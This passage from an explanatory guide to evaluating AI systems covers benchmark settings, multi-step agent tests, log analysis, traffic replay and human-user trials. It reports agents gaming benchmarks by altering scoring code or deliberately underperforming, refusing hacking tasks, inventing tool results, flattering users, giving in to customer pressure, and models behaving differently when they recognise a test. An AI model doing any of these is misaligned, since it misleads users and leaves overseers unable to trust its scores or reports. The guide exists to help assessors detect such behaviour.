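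When all ten models were then tested with settings as uniform as the benchmarks allowed, nine moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a test of 100 questions, all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. A company that had bought one of them because of its original rank might have chosen differently.

The first two cases in the table are extreme. Each affected one model in ten, and an assessor who looked at a few raw answers would notice the empty replies or error messages at once. The choice of rule for finding the answer changed the scores of eight models, but the median change was only 1.3 points. The new rankings also depend on decisions that others could reasonably make differently, such as using a language model to read and mark the answers. Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their version is the correct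 one, and they tested only cybersecurity benchmarks.

Small changes still matter when two models are close, and readers often can't find out which settings produced a published score. Berriche and colleagues needed nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. If a decision depends on a difference of a few points, the assessor should obtain the raw answers and run both models again with the same software.

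## Multi-step tests and the reading of logs

The shop could test its refund assistant in a sandbox, with a copy of the order database and a simulated customer, and let it handle a whole complaint. The situation at step 20 depends on what the assistant did in the first 19 steps, so nobody writes it in advance. Such a test can therefore reveal the mix-up of delivery dates even if nobody suspected it. But most of these tests still end in a single pass or fail, and the assessor has to read the log to find out what that result means.

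### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has k steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all k right is p^k. For p = 0.99 and k = 100:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
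| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Two models with accuracies of 99 and 99.9 per cent would differ by about nine answers on a benchmark of 1,000 single questions. If they had the same accuracies at each step of a 100-step task, and any error meant failure, the more accurate model would succeed more than twice as often.

Real steps are rarely independent, though. The exact chance of a perfect run is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, where each factor is the chance of getting that step right after getting all the earlier ones right. Errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 98 per cent of steps right on the other half, its average is still 99 per cent, but it completes about 57 per cent of its 100-step tasks (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^100).

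Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a step causes no lasting damage rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.8, that chance is 0.998, and the agent completes about 82 per cent of 100-step tasks. Separate questions can give an estimate of p, but measuring r requires a test that lets the agent continue after a mistake.

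### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models often recover badly when a user gives instructions a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. One maths problem about making 60 snowballs became five short messages, one of which mentioned that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times, and produced more than 200,000 conversations.

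Models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 93.0 to 46.0 per cent at writing database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 per cent at school maths. When the pieces came as a list in one message, models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the drop.

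Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues measured a model's "aptitude" by its 90th-percentile score on repeated attempts at the same instruction, and its "unreliability" by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when later messages should have changed it. Repeating all the pieces of the instruction at the end raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, still below the 93.0 per cent it scored when it had the full instruction from the start.

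The drop measured in simulated conversations could be too large, because few people reveal their needs one fact at a time and a real customer might point out a wrong answer. It could also be too small, because the simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and a conversation counted as a success if any answer along the way was right. Laban and colleagues think the drop in real use is probably larger.

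Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 per cent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. The article describes the drop as relative to the single-message list, on which models had already scored slightly lower than on the original instructions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Training can reduce the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer in a long conversation as they would if they had all the information at once. The models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance.

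Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested directly whether a model's earlier replies cause later errors. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did when given the full instruction. They then replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", sent the same user messages again and let the model write the rest. In 157 of these conversations, the answer could only be right or wrong. At least one such replacement turned failure into success in 48.4 per cent of those 157.

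This is good evidence that steps affect one another, but it doesn't mean that earlier replies cause half of all failures. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, which gave the model several chances to succeed, and most replacements changed nothing. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations, including successful ones, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

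### Success on every attempt

Because agents are inconsistent, their average success rate can hide how often they fail a user. A stricter measure is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes from start to finish in all k separate attempts.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 per cent of attempts. One always succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^5 (the chance that it succeeds in all five attempts at a task) is 80 per cent. The other has an 80 per cent chance on every attempt at every task, so its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A shop could use the first agent for the tasks it can do and give the others to staff, but with the second it can't tell in advance which customers will get a wrong answer.

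If an assessor runs task i a total of n_i times and the agent succeeds c_i times, the usual estimate over T tasks is:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(n_i, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task scores C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or about 22 per cent. This is lower than 0.8^5 because raising an observed success rate to the fifth power gives too high an estimate on average.

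### What the logs explain

Neither average success nor pass^k explains why an agent passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from other evaluators. They describe three threats to an evaluation: the score may not reflect the agent's ability, the ability may not carry over to real work, and a good score may hide dangerous behaviour. They give examples of each:

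| Threat | What the logs showed |
|---|---|
| The score is too high for the agent's ability | Agents copied answers from online copies of the benchmark, found the corrected code in a project's later history, or altered the scoring program |
| The score is too low for the agent's ability | Agents lacked a necessary tool, refused the task, gave correct answers that the grader rejected, or planned to answer wrongly on purpose |
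| The ability doesn't carry over to real work | Agents ran out of time, got stuck on pop-ups, or wrote working code that didn't meet a project's standards |
| A good score hides dangerous behaviour | Agents broke rules during successful runs, refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount, or considered deceiving the evaluators |

Some of these problems change scores considerably. Installing missing software packages raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10 per cent, and a scoring bug in another benchmark made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16 per cent too low. In a study of web agents that Kirgis and colleagues cite, nearly 40 per cent of the successful tasks involved a violation of the written policy, which the scores alone would not have shown.

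### Twenty-five flawed tasks out of fifty

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-bench Airline, which has 50 customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to use a booking database and follow the airline's policy. They examined logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Two language models then read the logs of failed runs, along with the policy and the official answer, and judged whether the task itself was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand and found 25 flawed ones:

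- In nine tasks, the official answer broke the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation. An agent that followed the rules would fail.
- In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous. In one of these, the simulated customer cancelled a booking instead of asking for a travel certificate.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading was faulty. One tool that should have upgraded a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

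Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Kirgis and colleagues write that the benchmark had "under-elicited" the agents' ability by nearly 50 per cent, because the original figure was 48 per cent lower than the corrected one.

Pass^5 rose from 20.8 per cent on 50 tasks to 40.0 per cent on 25, but the equivalent number of tasks passed barely changed, from 10.4 to 10. The agents had hardly ever passed the flawed tasks five times in a row, so removing them mainly lowered the total number of tasks. Nobody knows how the agents would do on repaired versions. The search also started from tasks with many failures, so it may have removed some that were merely hard. A separate check by researchers at Amazon agreed with the team on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa of about 0.64), so the list is reasonable, but other people would draw it up slightly differently.

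The logs also showed that some agents gave in to pressure from customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an undue refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The score doesn't separate these agents because a failed run counts the same whether the agent gave money away or made a harmless mistake. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a difference this large would matter to an airline because customers will keep pressing agents once they learn that it works.

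### Code that passes its tests

Logs aren't always enough to judge whether a result is useful. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares automated grading with the judgement of software maintainers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests on the code.

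Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change and, if not, why. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes were written by AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for differences in taste between reviewers. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

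Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or didn't solve the problem, which means the automated tests had missed errors.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The developers in Hua's study merged a much larger share of their changes, but they could correct the code first and mostly approved their own work.

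### A procedure for reading logs

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain how to turn a large collection of logs into evidence. Their example is a set of 40 hacking challenges on which models had done unexpectedly badly. The version below combines their steps into five and adds some details about reporting.

1. Choose a question that the logs can answer. "Why did the agents fail?" is too broad. Dubois and colleagues read a few logs, noticed that some agents had declined steps as "too dangerous", and decided to find out how often agents refused.
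2. Take a sample. Read logs of different lengths from both passed and failed runs, and some of them in full. Add runs that look odd, such as a success in very few steps or a run that reached its time limit.
3. Code the behaviour. Define each category, give examples of what does and doesn't belong in it, and include "other" for surprises. Dubois and colleagues used four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. For questions about the kind of error, the three levels described earlier can serve as categories. A language model can code a large collection, but it should quote the lines that support each decision.
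4. Validate the coding. Have people label a sample without seeing the model's labels, and then compare the two. This sample must include logs in which the model found nothing, because otherwise its misses will stay hidden.
5. Report how common the behaviour is in passed and failed runs separately. State how many logs were missing or unusable, how the sample was chosen, and how often the coding was wrong.

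In the hacking example, the model's labels matched the researcher's in 99 per cent of cases. That is an excellent result for a fairly clear-cut behaviour, but only one researcher labelled the cases. After looking at the results, the team also widened the definition of refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible, then tested the new definition on the same sample. A fresh sample would have been a better test, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend using one.

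### How the reading goes wrong

Automated log readers make mistakes that are easy to overlook. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but many refusals contained none of them. The language model they used next sometimes attempted the hacking challenge instead of grading the log. On τ-bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as flawed, 23 of which were among the 25 that people had identified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were on the list.

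False alarms are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain an attempt to delete customer records. A reader that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other runs will flag about 109 runs. An assessor can find the nine real attempts by reading all the flagged logs and discarding the false alarms, but reporting the number of flags as the number of attempts would overstate the problem about elevenfold.

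The one missed deletion is much harder to find. If the assessor reads 300 of the 9,891 unflagged logs and finds no deletions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on the deletion rate, so nearly 100 of those runs could still contain one.

Even a good reader may be unable to interpret a log with missing records. The reader cannot tell whether a shortcut was forbidden if the log leaves out the agent's instructions, or whether a failure was the agent's fault if it leaves out the grader's decision. Removing incomplete runs before the analysis, as Dubois and colleagues did, can also hide crashes.

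Many assessors read only the failed runs because they want to know what went wrong. Suppose an agent passes 900 runs and fails 100, and it breaks a rule in 20 per cent of the passed runs and 40 per cent of the failed ones. The failed runs contain 40 violations and the passed runs 180, so an assessor who reads only the failed runs will miss more than four fifths of the violations.

Such an assessor may also blame the wrong behaviour. They might conclude that repeated searches cause failure because the agent repeated a search in 70 per cent of its failed runs, without noticing that it did the same in 70 per cent of its successful runs. Even a clear difference between failed and successful runs doesn't prove that the behaviour causes failure, because difficult tasks may cause both more searches and more failures. To test for a cause, the assessor has to change the behaviour and run the task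 again, as Li and colleagues did with earlier replies.

### What a sandbox still hides

A sandbox contains only the difficulties that its builder included. A copy of the shop's order database on a quiet test machine may never time out, so the double refund may never appear.

Simulated users are usually more orderly than real ones. Laban suspects that people who change their minds mid-conversation would cause larger drops in performance than his simulated users did. A simulated customer also won't misread a correct answer and act on the mistake unless someone has written that into the test.

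An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later. Testers can remove the clues they find, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

Most sandboxes also return to their starting state after each run, so slow or delayed damage doesn't appear. An agent could delete a user's home directory at the end of a task, as a test user did at Hewlett-Packard, and still pass, because the test would end before anyone tried to log in again.

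## Replaying and monitoring real traffic

A shop that wants to change the model behind its assistant can run last month's customer messages through the new model and see how it answers before any customer uses it. OpenAI tried this on a large scale with ChatGPT, called it "deployment simulation", and compared its forecasts from these tests with what the models did after release.

### How a simulated deployment works

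Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
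5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These covered four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), and the study made forecasts for the last three. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 categories: eleven kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and nine others, most of them kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. A language model graded the replies.

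The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved its software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so it can be compared with replay in 27 cases across three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent). Over all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

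Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism. It couldn't predict a direction there because it had recorded no unsafe answers on that subject from any of the models. Without those three cases, the older test is right in seven out of ten, compared with nine out of ten for the newer method. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4, OpenAI also warns that error rates on Challenging Prompts do not represent average traffic, because the test is deliberately difficult.

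Replay also forecasts how often each behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, with a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even repeating the previous model's rates would give a high correlation.

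Replay didn't beat the assumption of no change. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The registered April forecasts had done a little better (p = 0.20) before the team found that it had copied one of the old rates wrongly. Replay predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmed because they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

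Four forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

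Replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier, by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed a lot, beating the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. An assessor sees only the forecasts, and eight of these differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In three of those eight, the real rate then moved in the opposite direction to the forecast. Comparing one replay with another, as the team did when it predicted directions, is safer because errors that affect both replays partly cancel.

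Replay can also reveal new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search in step 3 would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the search afterwards. The search found nothing new in real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the search notices every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

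### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the model's normal conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 give new answers to messages it had already answered for its own users. The conversations were the same kind as in real use, so a large difference in rates had to come from the replay's artificial conditions.

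Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different software from what runs ChatGPT. It has since fixed this, but only new forecasts can show how much the fix helps.

Replaying traffic is harder when the model uses tools that depend on changing data. Suppose the shop replays a refund request from last month. The order database now shows that the customer has already received the money, so the new model faces a different situation from the old one. If the new model uses the live database, it could also send a second refund.

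OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the imitator had these resources, the second model chose the simulated version 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without them. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But the sample included only sessions for which the full state of the code was available, and a convincing tool response can still be wrong.

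Rates also drift while a model is in use, and they typically varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this drift. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

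| Measure | Traditional tests | Replay | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the finished conversation, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0–26.8% | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The first row shows how easy the conversations are to recognise, but doesn't show that the model noticed anything while it was working. The judgements mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The 26.8 per cent in the second row comes from a group of 15 tests, and nearly all the cases were in one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In most of the others, the model hardly ever mentioned being tested.

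Evaluation awareness distorts results only if it changes what the model does. Several experiments suggest that it can:

- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness made models act covertly more often, and adding it made them do so less. He works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.
- In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers studied how models' own values bias their answers. A note saying that the model was in an evaluation greatly reduced this bias.
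- *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes an experiment that altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being in a test. This significantly affected how safely they behaved, but the effect differed between models.
- Bharadwaj cites work by the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that awareness makes some models look safer than they are.

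Other results, however, suggest that recognising a test has little effect on how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being in a test from models' reasoning, and the answers changed little or not at all. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic made tests of cheating more realistic by using real instructions, tools and code. The share of tests that passed as real rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the models cheated about as often as before.

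Part of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases in which the model Qwen3-32B reasoned that the user was testing its abilities from cases in which it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first group. If the two kinds of awareness have large but opposite effects, an experiment that mixes them could find a small average effect.

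A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models and could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the models' internal activity. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model was unaware of a test just because its log contains no mention of one.

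Awareness of being tested does seem to change how some models behave in some tests, often for the better. No standard correction exists, so assessors should treat good results on easily recognised safety tests as possibly too favourable. Replay avoids most of this problem for ordinary chat, but it can't replace tests of dangerous situations, because those seldom occur in ordinary conversations.

### What replay leaves out

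A replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture whether a customer would object to a misread delivery date or act on it. People may also start asking for different things once they learn what a new model can do. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but their estimates didn't improve much.

Privacy rules and technical limits also exclude a lot of traffic. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. People may choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so some kinds of misbehaviour could be more common in the excluded conversations.

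Replaying traffic can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the detection formula given earlier, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Williams and colleagues were also measuring their own company's models, with its own graders and private data. They registered their forecasts and reported unfavourable results, which makes the study more credible, but outsiders can't repeat it. Because they used the same grader before and after release, its errors can go unnoticed. If it misses half of the lies about tools, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will be half of what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

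Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. The team tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It may work less well for other companies' models because the conversations were with ChatGPT.

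### The flattering update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through:

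| Check before release | What it showed | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Generally good results | None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the release | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | It measured approval and usage, which don't distinguish help from flattery |
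| Experts trying out the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |

The A/B test missed the flaw even though it ran with real users, and only the experts gave a warning. Testing under real conditions doesn't help if the measure of success goes up when the flaw appears. The same problem had occurred in training, where OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

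OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. It isn't clear that its later replay method would have caught this update. The method's 20 categories include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not ordinary flattery, so only its search for new misbehaviour could have flagged the update.

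### Faults in the servers

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's software made its Claude models give worse answers, although the models themselves hadn't changed. The company describes them in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it worse, and in the worst hour 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers.
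- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Also in late August, new code triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that prepares code to run on the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

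Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers, and an initial release to a small group of users, but none of these caught the faults in time. The company says its benchmarks were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss them.

A benchmark could have revealed little about the first fault. If 1,000 questions had gone through the faulty routing in early August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong, its score would have fallen by less than one point. For a model that scores 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves the result by more than that. The fault would not have affected a benchmark run on separate servers.

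Spot checks and small releases can easily miss faults like these for a similar reason. The compiler bug could spoil one reply but not the next reply to the same question, and its behavior sometimes changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Replaying old conversations would have helped only if the replay had used the same servers and software that handled real users' requests.

Some users complained about the problem in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't investigate until late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Many users had no trouble, but others had it repeatedly because once the system had sent a person's message to the wrong server, it tended to send later ones there too.

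Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. Complaints returned the following spring. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cancelled subscriptions over poor performance before the company published another explanation.

### Monitoring after release

Anthropic's first fault shows why assessors shouldn't monitor only the overall failure rate. Suppose an assistant normally fails on 5 per cent of requests, and one faulty server, which handles 0.8 per cent of them, fails on half. The overall rate rises to:

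0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% ≈ 5.4%

If a service gets 10,000 requests a day and one faulty server handles about 80 of them, failing on 40 when four would be normal, the total rises by only about 36 failures, which could easily be chance. Anyone who looks at each server separately will see the problem on the first day. The log therefore has to record which server, model version and settings produced each reply.

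It should also record every change to the system, including routine ones. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a server change it had made that day. If engineers had seen the times of changes and complaints side by side, they would at least have known where to look first.

The GPT-4o update showed that monitoring needs measures that don't depend on users' approval. The graders from a replay can provide some of these, and running them on real traffic also tests the forecasts. But they cover only known problems, so someone should also read a sample of complaints and, where users have consented, a random sample of ordinary conversations. A company can limit the harm from any problems found this way by releasing an update to a few users first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

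## Trials with human users

Replaying old messages shows how a new model answers them, but not what people do with the answers. A user may leave out a fact the system needs, misread a correct reply or ignore it. An assessor has to test the same system alone and with people to find out how much these behaviors matter.

### The same system, alone and with people

Take an assistant that helps nurses decide which patients to see first. A trial needs three conditions:

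| Condition | How the work is done | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | The assistant receives each complete written case | What it can do when nobody leaves anything out |
| People alone | Nurses use their normal tools and procedures | The standard that the assistant has to beat |
| People with the system | Nurses decide for themselves what to ask the assistant and whether to follow it | What is likely to happen in practice |

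Suppose the assistant alone gives the right priority in 90 per cent of cases, nurses alone in 80 per cent, and nurses with the assistant in 82 per cent. The assistant then improves the nurses' work by two percentage points, but nurses using it still score eight points lower than the assistant alone. A benchmark would show only the 90 per cent. A trial that didn't test nurses alone would show the 82 per cent, but not that nurses do almost as well by themselves.

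The assessor can run the trial as follows:

1. Choose tasks from real records, including vague and urgent cases, and have specialists agree on the right answers in advance. Nurses should meet each case as they would at work, for example through an actor who plays the patient. If they get the written case, they can simply copy it into the assistant.
2. Recruit people like the future users, including inexperienced ones.
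3. Assign the conditions at random. If each nurse does some cases with the assistant and some without, differences between nurses matter less, but what they learn from the assistant may carry over to the other cases.
4. Use the same model version, instructions and settings throughout, and reset the system between sessions.
5. Fix the main outcome before the trial starts. Here it would be the share of patients who get the right priority, not how much the nurses like the assistant.
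6. Keep the log, a screen recording and each nurse's final decision, and interview the nurses straight afterwards.

A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

A trial that compares the success rates of two groups needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² cases per group, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference the assessor wants to detect. With that many cases, the trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Telling a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent takes about 200 cases per group, but telling 80 per cent from 82 per cent takes about 6,200.

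The formula assumes the cases are independent. If each nurse handles m cases, and results from the same nurse have a correlation of ρ, the assessor should divide the total number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent cases.

After the trial, the assessor can look for the cause of the eight-point drop in cases where the assistant was right when tested alone but the nurse using it was wrong. If the nurse left out a symptom, the assessor can add it to her message and run the assistant again. If the assistant now answers correctly, the omission mattered. If the nurse received the right answer and rejected it, the interview may show whether she misunderstood the assistant or had a good reason to distrust it.

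### The ARIA pilot

NIST tested chatbots alone and with people in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without revealing later episodes, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip.

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses harmless tasks as substitutes for more serious ones. Spoilers, for example, stand in for dangerous information that a model should withhold. The plan requires every application to go through three kinds of test. In model testing, it receives fixed prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might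 cook.

Trained annotators labelled the conversations from all three tests, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST turned the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
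|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
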